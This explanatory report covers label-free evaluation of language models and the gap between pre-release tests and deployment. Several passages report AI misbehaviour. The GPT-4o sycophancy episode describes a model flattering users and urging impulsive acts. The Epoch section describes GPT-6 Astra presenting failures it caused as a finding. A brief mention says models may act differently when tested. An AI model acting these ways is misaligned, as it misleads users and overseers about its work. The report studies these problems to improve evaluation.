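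A developer can prove without any labels that two models share some errors. The developer asks each model, separately, whether 61 is less than 72 and whether 61 is more than 72. Only one of these claims can be true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models accept both claims in the same 6 of 100 such pairs, they share at least 6 errors.

This check gives a guaranteed minimum without assuming that errors are independent, because the logic of the claims provides a little ground truth. But it misses cases where two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, since their answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues could certify 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text outputs, depending on the dataset. Training a model to be consistent would make the check less sensitive, because the model would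 contradict itself less often without necessarily making fewer errors.

### Agreement before and after a shift

A developer who has labels for an old set of questions can also use agreement between models to estimate accuracy on a new set. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that, on many datasets, neural networks that are more accurate on the old inputs are also more accurate on the new ones, and that their accuracies fall on a straight line after a standard rescaling. When this happens, the agreement rates of pairs of models fall on nearly the same line. The developer can fit the line to the agreement rates, which need no labels, and use it to estimate each model's new accuracy from its old one.

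The models have to be different enough for this to work. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned many copies of the same language model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested the method on passages from Reddit. The estimates were off by an average of 3.5% of the true score when the copies started with different random weights in their final layer, and by 9.6% when they differed only in the order of the training data. Copies this similar keep agreeing on the new inputs even when they get more of them wrong, so the method underestimates the drop in accuracy.

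### Tests of agreement and peer grading

In an early test on industrial data, Du, Advani and colleagues (2023, *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling*) used disagreement within a group of models to estimate the error rate in extracting key phrases from text. In the best case, the estimate's average error was 0.4%. On average, the method did 13.8% better than using another language model's answers as labels.

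Ranking models is easier than estimating their accuracy, because a bias that is the same for every model cancels out. In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) had each model in a group of three judge the other two, to find the worst. Repeating this over many groups gave a full ranking close to the true one on summarization, multiple-choice and dialogue tasks.

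Newer methods have models grade one another on a larger scale. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents graded each other's answers, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with true accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The agents' scores for their own answers had a correlation of 0.54. *CoEval* (2026) ranked 13 models with a rank correlation of 0.88 to the true order. Giving less weight to questions that didn't separate the models, and to judges that disagreed with the rest, raised the correlation to 0.95.

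The 13 models ranged from GPT-4o down to Llama 3.2 1B, and ranking such unequal models is much easier than choosing between two similar ones. Giving less weight to judges that disagree with the others is also risky, because a judge that is much better than the rest could be the only one that is right and would still lose weight.

### Repeated answers and reworded questions

A developer with only one model can ask it the same question many times and measure how often it gives its most common answer. This assumes that answers vary more when the model is likely to be wrong.

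For longer replies, the developer first has to group answers that mean the same thing. *HalluScan* (2026) describes semantic entropy, which puts two responses in the same group if each implies the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of responses in group *k*, then

semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Suppose 7 of 10 responses give 1919 as the date of a treaty, in different wordings, and the other 3 give 1920. The entropy over the two dates is 0.61. If all 10 give 1920, the entropy is 0, even if the right answer is 1919. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), this method can detect only some false statements, mainly fabricated ones that change from one response to the next.

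*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested repeated sampling with 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family. Participants in a graduate course asked the models hard science questions from GPQA Diamond and math problems from AIME, 50 times each. Answers with more agreement were more likely to be right, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

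Some of the GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they are. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, but Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of Claude Opus 4.7, which was highly consistent on 88% of the questions and wrong on 36% of those.

*Evaluations with No Labels* proposes changing an input in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as rewording a question, and measuring how often the answer changes. This can reveal inconsistencies that repeated sampling misses, and a developer can do it on live traffic. If a question has one right answer and the model answers two versions of it differently, at least one answer must be wrong. So if the answer changes on 20% of questions, the average error rate across the two versions is at least 10%. A low rate of change doesn't show that a model is accurate, though, because a model that always answers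 "yes" would never change its answer.

Ding's test shuffled the order of the multiple-choice options. GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same across orders on only 56% of 48 questions. Some of its apparent certainty was a bias toward particular positions in the list.

Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, check whether a model's direct answer matches the one it reaches in steps. For "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", the steps are to find the year, then the president, then his wife. They tested 12 models on two-step questions from four datasets. They fitted a line relating consistency to accuracy on 11 of the models and used it to predict the accuracy of the twelfth. The average error was 3.0 points, compared with 4.6 when they used agreement among ten repeated answers instead of consistency.

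This is the most accurate result for language models here, but it still depends on labels. The line was fitted to the other models' graded results on the same datasets, so a developer with those answer keys could have graded the twelfth model directly. People had also written the steps. A harder test would be to fit the line on one set of questions and use it on another with no answer key.

### Guessing a score from a model's name

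Evaluators can even estimate a model's accuracy before it has answered any questions. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system, some public facts about it and a few questions from a benchmark, and asked what fraction of the benchmark the system would get right.

On 277 combinations of system and benchmark, the prediction's typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.168, compared with 0.197 for always guessing 50%. The prediction was about as accurate as an estimate from four of the system's graded answers, though the 90% interval runs from 0 to 10 answers. On 400 combinations from newly collected benchmarks, the prediction's error was 0.13, compared with 0.25 for always guessing 50%, and the prediction was as accurate as an estimate from eight graded answers.

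Most of the information came from the system's name. In a smaller test with 71 combinations, Opus had an error of 0.141 with the name and 0.211 without it, barely better than the 0.217 for a constant guess. The method therefore uses prior knowledge of a system's general ability and doesn't evaluate its answers.

That makes it least useful for new systems and new tasks. On eight benchmarks released after Opus's training data ended, it ordered pairs of systems correctly only 2 percentage points more often than ranking the newer system higher did, and the difference could be due to chance. Deployed products usually have the same problem, since nobody has published scores for their users' requests.

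The guess can still be a starting point when there are very few labels. Shan and colleagues move it a quarter of the way toward 50%, then give it the same weight as four graded answers. If Opus guesses 80%, the starting value is 72.5%. If the system then gets 2 of its first 4 graded answers right, the estimate becomes (2 + 4 × 0.725)/8 = 61%. In their simulations, the starting guess made almost no difference after about seven graded answers.

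### Finding changes and choosing what to label

Signals that can't establish a model's accuracy can still help a developer notice a change. If average confidence has stayed near 85% for months and drops to 70% in a day, the inputs or the model have probably changed. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that uses disagreement between models to raise an alarm when accuracy has probably fallen, while ignoring harmless changes in the inputs. The method worked on image and healthcare data, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about the type of change. No such alarm would detect the store's new returns policy, because the policy doesn't change any of these signals.

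Reviewers can also use these signals to find the answers or topics most likely to have problems. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's test on user prompts, the entropy measurements for Llama 3.1 8B perfectly separated the four worst of the 11 categories from the rest. For Ministral 3 3B, the measurements did worse than chance, so a developer should check a few flagged cases before relying on the signals.

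The yes/no example shows how agreement between models can help a reviewer choose which answers to label. The two models disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions, and the first model is wrong on 100 of those. A reviewer who labels disagreements will find one of its errors in every two answers on average, compared with one in five when choosing at random. But a reviewer who labels only disagreements will miss the first model's other 100 errors, which are among the 800 questions on which the models agree.

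To estimate accuracy, the developer has to label random samples from both groups and weight the results by group size. With the best split, about 27% of the labels go to the disagreements, and 100 labels then give about as precise an estimate as 120 labels on answers chosen at random from the full set. Agreement is much more useful here for finding errors than for measuring how common they are.

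## What do user reactions and later outcomes reveal after release?

Some deployed products eventually get labels without anyone hiring reviewers. An event shows whether a forecast was right, developers keep or replace a piece of code, and a customer whose problem wasn't solved writes back. Users also react to replies by rating them, rephrasing a question or leaving. These records come from real use and cost little to collect. But they often arrive late and for only some answers, and the model's output can influence them.

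### Forecasts that resolve

Metaculus' *FutureEval*, a series of forecasting tournaments, is about as close as a live task gets to a labeled test. Developers compete for $50,000 in prizes every four months by entering bots that assign probabilities to future events. One question in the spring of 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Nobody knew the answer when the bots made their forecasts, so it couldn't have been in their training data.

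In the spring season, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of them, and the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and combined their forecasts. It then compared the result with the Pros' combined forecast on the 99 shared questions, which served as a held-out set.

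A single outcome says little about a forecaster, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time. Metaculus therefore averages a score over many questions. For a yes/no question, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(*p*_bots / *p*_Pros)

where each *p* is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. Suppose the bots say 80% and the Pros say 70%. If the event happens, the bots gain 13 points, and if it doesn't, they lose 41. A team can therefore win most of the questions and still be roughly level on average. In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, and the bots' average was −1.25 (95% interval: −4.87 to 2.37).

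Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an even closer result for the following season:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is too small to show which team is better (*p* = 0.935). The improvement since 2025 is much clearer, because the interval for the second quarter of 2025 was entirely below zero (−28.63 to −11.41). ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, also found that AI models have likely caught up with the best human forecasters.

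"Bots" here means a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten Pros still ranked above every individual bot.

The main drawback is delay. Wilson published the summer results on December 1 for questions that ran from May to August, and developers had released stronger models by then. Metaculus also runs a smaller tournament every two weeks, but faster results require questions that resolve sooner. Neither tournament can test forecasts about the next decade.

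Every forecast, good or bad, gets an outcome, except on the few questions that Metaculus annuls. The bots' forecasts are also unlikely to affect what happens. With most deployed products, some outputs never get a known outcome, and the outputs can affect what happens.

### Code that projects merge and later change

Coding agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can merge or reject. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 of these. Projects merged 65% of those from Cursor, 59% from Claude Code, 54% from Devin and 43% from GitHub Copilot. These rates don't measure which agent is better, because the agents worked on different projects and tasks. Projects merged fewer bug fixes and performance improvements than other kinds of change, so an agent that gets more of that work will tend to have a lower rate.

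The decision to merge is also a noisy label, because people may reject changes that were fine or merge changes that nobody checked. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites one study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent requests showed a clear failure by the agent, and another in which 61.4% of agent requests had no recorded human review.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged pull requests written by agents for 30 days each. In 22.9% of cases, another change labeled as a fix touched one of the same files. The share fell to 4.5% when they counted only later changes that actually corrected the earlier one, as classified by a model grader that had been checked against human labels. In projects with changes from both agents and people, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% interval: 1.10 to 2.39).

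This is decent evidence that agents' changes needed more correction, but 4.5% isn't their error rate, because a bug leads to a fix only if somebody notices it and thinks it worth fixing. The same agent supplied 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes. Agents may repair small faults that a busy person would have left alone, which would raise their count of fixes even if their changes had no more bugs.

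Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. If a developer compared a model released a week ago with one released a month ago, the newer model would seem to need half as many fixes even if the two were equally good. The developer has to count fixes over the same number of days for both models.

Other researchers measure how long merged lines of code last before someone changes them. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines and found that agents' code was not modified sooner than people's. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), tested how much such results depend on the method. It varied nine choices, such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests, and ran 88 analyses.

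Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer, and the choice of method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, which works autonomously, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects found that Devin's code was modified sooner. When they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, only 3 did, no more than would occur by chance.

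Even a perfect measure of how long code survives wouldn't measure whether it is correct, because developers rewrite correct code when they add features, and incorrect code can last for years in unused parts of a program.

### Support tickets that stay closed

Customer service has a similar problem, because companies often count silence as success. SparrowDesk, a vendor of support software, charges $0.70 for each conversation its AI resolves. A conversation doesn't count as resolved if the customer replies within 24 hours, but a later reply starts a new conversation and the original still counts. A conversation can therefore count as resolved even if the customer gave up, or tried the suggested fix two days later and found that it didn't work.

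Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* introduces separate categories for "contained" and "verified" resolutions. Companies can also track how often customers come back, known as the retrial rate. In a study of Alibaba's customer service, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), this rate rose significantly for chats that AI could handle in one of the robustness checks, and the main analysis pointed the same way. Such a rise can be a sign of unresolved problems, but customers may also return because contacting support has become easier.

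### When outcomes surface for only some answers

Researchers call outcomes like these selective labels when the chance of seeing the truth is related to the truth itself. The resulting error can be enormous. Suppose a store's assistant gives 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong. Customers who got a wrong answer are more likely to write back, so the outcome surfaces for 30% of the wrong answers but only 5% of the right ones:

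| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Answers with a visible outcome | 40 | 60 | 40% |

More data won't help. With a million answers, the visible accuracy would still be 40%.

The visible accuracy would instead be too high if customers believed most of the wrong answers and never found out.

Inverse-probability weighting, a standard statistical correction, counts each visible case as 1/π cases, where π is the probability that a case of that kind becomes visible. If π is 20%, each visible case counts as five.

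The correction works well when visibility depends on something the developer can observe. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions come from business customers, who get right answers 90% of the time, and half from private customers, who get them 70% of the time. Outcomes surface for 20% of the business answers and 4% of the private ones, regardless of whether the answer was right:

| | Visible right | Visible wrong | Weight | Weighted right | Weighted total |
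|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 90 | 10 | 5 | 450 | 500 |
| Private | 14 | 6 | 25 | 350 | 500 |

The visible accuracy is 104/120, or 87%, because business customers are overrepresented. The weighted accuracy is 800/1,000, the true 80%.

In the earlier example, an outcome's chance of surfacing depends on whether the answer was right. Weights of 20 for right answers and 3.33 for wrong ones would give the true accuracy, but the developer can't calculate them without knowing how many right answers never surfaced. The developer can observe only that 100 of 1,000 outcomes surfaced, which gives every case a weight of 10 and leaves the estimate at 40%.

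A different assistant could produce the same records. If it gave 400 right and 600 wrong answers, and 10% of each surfaced, the developer would also see 40 right and 60 wrong. Without further assumptions, the developer can conclude only that accuracy is between 4%, if every hidden answer is wrong, and 94%, if every hidden answer is right.

A random audit solves this because the developer randomly selects the answers to check, so right and wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. If experts label 100 randomly chosen answers, about 80 will be right, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

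The outcomes that surfaced are still useful. The developer could keep those 100 labels and audit 100 of the 900 hidden answers instead. About 84.4% of the hidden answers are right, so the estimate is

(40 + 0.844 × 900)/1,000 = 80%

The margin is now about 6.4 points, because the developer only has to estimate the hidden part.

The experts have to label every answer in the sample. If they skip 20 of the 100 because the questions are too hard, the labels become selective again, and the skipped answers could move the result by up to 20 percentage points.

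### When the model changes the outcome

Outcomes can mislead even if the developer sees all of them. Suppose the store's assistant wrongly tells a customer that the warranty has expired. The customer doesn't file a claim, so the store has no reason to check the warranty. A correct warning can also look like a mistake. If a model predicts that a server will fail and an engineer replaces a part, the server keeps running and the log shows a false alarm.

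In both cases, the developer would need to know what would have happened if the model had said something else. A test set with fixed answers doesn't have this problem, because the model's response can't change the answer key.

A feedback loop arises when the model's output affects the data that the developer later uses to judge or train it. For example, poor answers can cause users to leave, which changes whose ratings the developer collects. Suppose 600 users get good answers and approve of 90% of them, while 400 get poor answers and approve of 50%. If everyone asks and rates equally often, approval is 74%. If half of the 400 then leave, approval rises to 80% although the model hasn't changed.

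Training on ratings creates a stronger loop, because the model then learns whatever raises them, including the raters' mistakes.

### What user reactions show about correctness

Developers can collect reactions to far more answers than experts could ever check. But each kind of reaction has reasons to occur that have nothing to do with correctness:

| Reaction | Why a right answer may look bad | Why a wrong answer may look good |
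|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user dislikes the news. | The user can't spot the error. |
| Editing the output | The user prefers another style. | The user doesn't check it. |
| Retrying or rephrasing | The first request left something out. | The user gives up instead. |
| Accepting a suggestion | The user has already found another solution. | The user accepts it without reading it. |
| Continuing to use the product | The user's project ends. | The user has no better option. |

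Ratings are also rare. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated only about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers also used a model to look for praise or frustration in the developers' next messages, which gave a signal for about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative.

The model's reading of each message matched human labels 75% of the time, which validates it as a measure of mood. The researchers note that a user can be frustrated by a correct answer or happy with a subtly wrong one. Mood was also only weakly related to continued use. The correlation between a developer's average sentiment in one four-week period and whether they returned in the next was 0.15.

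Users rarely rate replies, and their ratings don't cover all problems equally. In interviews for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs buttons for unhelpful or irrelevant replies. When a reply seemed harmful or the product had a technical fault, some looked for a way to report the problem instead. A developer who counts only thumbs-down clicks may therefore miss some of the most serious failures.

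People often ask a model questions because they don't know the answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants searched for information with a chatbot that sometimes gave a wrong answer. When it did, participants who trusted it more were less likely to end up with the correct answer. Users can therefore be satisfied with an answer that has misled them.

Evidence from a live product supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a user's unfounded suspicion that their family was spying on them. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief.

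Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the model's advice or adopted its moral judgments and there were signs of harm, often expressions of regret. This suggests that ratings can reflect harm only when users recognize it. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who choose to rate aren't typical of all users.

Praise can reward bad behavior. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that praise was rare and that the requests leading to it were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were praising the model for going along with a harmful request.

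Written complaints are more informative than clicks, because they often identify the mistake. Liu and colleagues used the content of complaints to produce better training examples. This helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) report more optimistic results in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good responses, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted all users instead of only inactive ones. A small model fixed 42.7% of the errors on its own and 77.9% with feedback. Feedback raised a larger model's rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. On complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the small model's rate from 26% to 53% and the larger model's from 70% to 89%.

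The results with planted errors are the stronger evidence. For real complaints, another model labeled whether the problem was solved, and its labels agreed only weakly with human labels (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). A complaint also counted as solved if the new response did what the user asked, even if the first response had no error, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Only 47.9% of the real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question.

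Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suggest why earlier studies found feedback unhelpful. They selected real cases in which only the response written with feedback had solved the problem. A model grader preferred that response 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The grader lacked information that the user had supplied, so it often missed the improvement.

### How an A/B test works

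To find out whether a new version causes better reactions, a developer can run an A/B test. Suppose the store wants to know whether a new assistant reduces repeat contacts:

1. The store chooses one main outcome in advance, such as whether a customer writes again within seven days.
2. A computer randomly assigns 10,000 customers to the old version and 10,000 to the new one, and each customer keeps the same version throughout.
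3. Both versions run during the same weeks, so a holiday or a delivery problem affects both groups.
4. The store counts the outcome for everyone assigned, including customers who stop using the assistant.
5. If 20% of the old group and 18% of the new group write again, the difference is −2 points, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/10,000 + 0.18 × 0.82/10,000) = 1.1 points

The versions were assigned at random, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance, which the margin of error accounts for. The store can therefore conclude that the new version reduced repeat contacts.

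Without random assignment, even a large difference is hard to interpret. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) compared a new customer service agent with an older system, using 1,508 reviewed sessions from each. Reviewers found the agent accurate in 89.52% of sessions and the older system in 79.00%. The margin of error on the 10.5-point difference is less than 3 points, so sampling luck is not a plausible explanation. But customers reached the two systems by different routes and may have asked different questions, so the researchers are right to call the comparison descriptive.

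Randomly assigning customers to an old or new assistant shows the new assistant's effect only on the outcome that the developer records. If a store records repeat contacts and finds fewer with its new assistant, the assistant may have solved more problems, or it may have given wrong answers so confidently that fewer customers came back. A larger test would measure the reduction more precisely without showing which explanation is right.

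Customers' ratings are easier to interpret alongside other outcomes. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports A/B tests of five agents that tracked customers' ratings, how many managed without human help, how many returned, and how often automatic graders found a failure. For an agent that helps customers with overdue loans, the rating rose by 40 points, and the other three measures also improved. Charm alone would not easily explain all four improvements, although none of the four directly measures whether the advice was right. A/B tests also pick up the effects of outages, because they measure the whole product. In another of the tests, the share of customers who managed without human help dipped because some requests to the model temporarily failed.

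Thumbs ratings are hard to compare across versions because the version can affect who rates. Suppose that in an A/B test, each version gives 100,000 replies. The old one gets 300 thumbs up and 300 thumbs down, and the new one gets 300 up and 200 down. Approval among raters rises from 50% to 60%. The new version caused fewer thumbs-down clicks, but that doesn't show that users liked its replies better, since annoyed users may have left without clicking.

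To measure the effect on correctness, a developer can randomly sample replies from each group and have experts label them without knowing which version produced each one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of misleading user signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

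The update combined several changes, partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. It presented this as an early assessment and didn't report an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

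*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) gives a similar explanation, that a reward model trained to predict thumbs ratings was probably too easy to exploit. Lambert also relays researcher John Schulman's remark that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. This is normally the case with thumbs ratings. A person who wrote a business plan has a stake in it that a stranger comparing two replies doesn't, and may prefer to hear that it's brilliant.

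Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to launch.

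The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

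OpenAI's offline tests could detect a decline in skills such as math and coding, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. This was a gap in coverage more than a lack of ground truth, because a tester can check for sycophancy by, for example, presenting the same quarrel once from each side and seeing whether the model tells both people they are right. OpenAI already had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't part of the launch process.

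The A/B test recorded thumbs ratings, choices between two replies, and usage. At best, it could establish that the update made users approve of the model more or use it more, but not whether the approval was deserved. Testing more users would only have made the misleading result more certain. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs ratings, so higher ratings weren't independent evidence of improvement.

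The expert testers could notice a fault that nobody had thought to measure, but they couldn't say how often it would occur, and they didn't clearly identify it. Sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of their testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Lambert thinks researchers and engineers naturally trust measurements over gut feelings, and that many good scores make it easy to believe the scores cover everything important.

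User feedback after the launch revealed the sycophancy, even though user ratings had probably contributed to it. The public backlash included examples and explanations, which an average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't. But it couldn't show what share of replies were sycophantic, because people post the most striking ones. OpenAI would have needed to audit a random sample of replies to estimate that share. It could have graded them against the Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, which already discouraged sycophancy.

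OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its offline and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing. For some launches, it would add an early trial with users who volunteer to give direct feedback. It would also treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

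OpenAI's most important promise was to let proxy measurements or testers' impressions block a launch even when the A/B results look good. This policy would probably have stopped the April update if OpenAI had taken the testers' doubts seriously enough. It will also delay some good updates, because testers can dislike a harmless or even helpful change. OpenAI did not report how often its testers' doubts had turned out to be right. It could find out by recording their verdict before each launch and comparing it with a random audit afterward.

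## How well do tests before release predict behavior after it?

Developers test a model before release partly to forecast how it will behave afterward. The forecast for GPT-4o's April 2025 update failed because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. A forecast can also fail when the developer tests for the right thing and grades it correctly, because testing differs from real use in four main ways:

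- Users send different inputs from those in the test, which is the problem of distribution shift.
- The released model runs inside a product, which may add instructions, memories of earlier chats, search results and other tools.
- A person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its reply.
- The model may recognize a test and behave differently during it.

### Cleaner inputs and clearer tasks

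GitHub scans code for passwords and access keys left in by mistake. Many of the strings it flags only look like secrets, so GitHub built a system that uses a language model to filter out false alarms. *How to evaluate LLMs before production* explains why clean test examples were poor predictors of the model's behavior after release. A test example often contains only one suspicious string, but a real file may contain several, and the model can mix them up. Asked about a variable called `candidate_value`, it might give a plausible explanation of a nearby one called `example_token`, because that name sounds more like a secret. Tests with one string per example can't reveal this mistake, so GitHub kept the surrounding code and distractions in its test set.

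Missing a real credential can do more harm than showing an extra alert, so GitHub also set a limit on missed credentials in advance and rejected any version of the model that exceeded it. Suppose the scanner flags 1,000 strings, 400 of which are real credentials, and the model removes 570 of the 600 false alarms but also 8 real credentials. Developers then see 422 alerts, and 93% of them are real instead of 40%, but 2% of the real credentials no longer trigger an alert.

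Records from the live product couldn't reliably show which alerts were correct. A developer may dismiss an alert because it was false, but also because they have already replaced the credential, accept the risk or need to get on with their work. GitHub recommends reviewing important or ambiguous cases by hand.

The final system cut false alarms by 95% on the test set while staying within the limit on misses. GitHub treated this as grounds for starting experiments on live traffic but doesn't report their results. The case is therefore useful as an account of what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how close the 95% was to the reduction on live traffic.

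Tasks at work can also be less clearly defined than those in a benchmark. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results against the rubric items that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

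Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% each. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it, so the scores don't mean that the models could take over 65% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A benchmark of ready-made problems would rarely catch this kind of error.

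The average score also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out a task that models can do lowers the average below what it would be for the full job.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

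Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Astra matches Fable on the index and solves extremely hard problems, but says it often struggles to work out what the user wanted. Benchmark questions usually specify the task, so this weakness would barely affect the index. This is a commentator's impression, and it doesn't explain why the other models fell short too. Epoch's tasks also come from a single research group, so the leading models might already meet another employer's standard.

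### The same question in a user's own account

A model can answer the same question differently in a product than in a benchmark. Most benchmarks send each question to a model with no memory of earlier conversations, whereas ChatGPT can use stored memories about the user and Gemini can use the user's search history.

In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy the replies into a survey. They call this a field evaluation. For comparison, they sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user history.

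Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as restaurants, films and haircuts. On all nine, the answers varied more in users' accounts than in isolated calls. When asked to recommend companies, for example, the models named Tesla 93% of the time in isolated calls and 35% of the time in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. The more varied recommendations were not necessarily worse, since people with different tastes may want different suggestions.

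The other four prompts had stored answers. Two were medical questions from MMLU, and two came from ETHICS, a test of basic moral concepts. On the medical questions, answers varied more across users' accounts than across isolated calls. On one of these questions, the answers users received covered all four options, including the three wrong ones.

We can't tell from these four questions how much accuracy falls in general. Wang and colleagues chose questions on which the models' answers varied in isolated calls, so that the answers wouldn't all be obviously correct. Answers to most benchmark questions would probably vary less. Both models are also old, and the products differ from isolated calls in more than having information about the user. The products may add their own instructions, for example, so the study measures the effect of the whole product better than the effect of personalization.

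To test more questions, the researchers simulated users. Some had a short written profile, and others had a past conversation from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. The researchers ran a 514-question version of MMLU with ten simulated users of each kind. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, every score from these runs was lower than every score from the isolated runs.

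With a chat history, GPT-4o mini answered 23% of the questions in at least one way that it hadn't in ten isolated tries. Some of these new answers would appear by chance, though. If a model gives a certain answer 5% of the time, there is a 24% chance that the answer will be missing from one set of ten tries and present in the next.

The spread in scores was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on one MMLU leaderboard, and Wang and colleagues argue that personalization could therefore completely reorder the ranking. The order would change only if personalization affected the leading models differently. If a chat history lowered every model's score by 3 points, the leaderboard scores would be too high but the order would stay the same. Developers could check for such differences by using simulated users to test every model they compare, and Wang and colleagues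 released their field data so that others can check how realistic those users are.

### What people do with the answers

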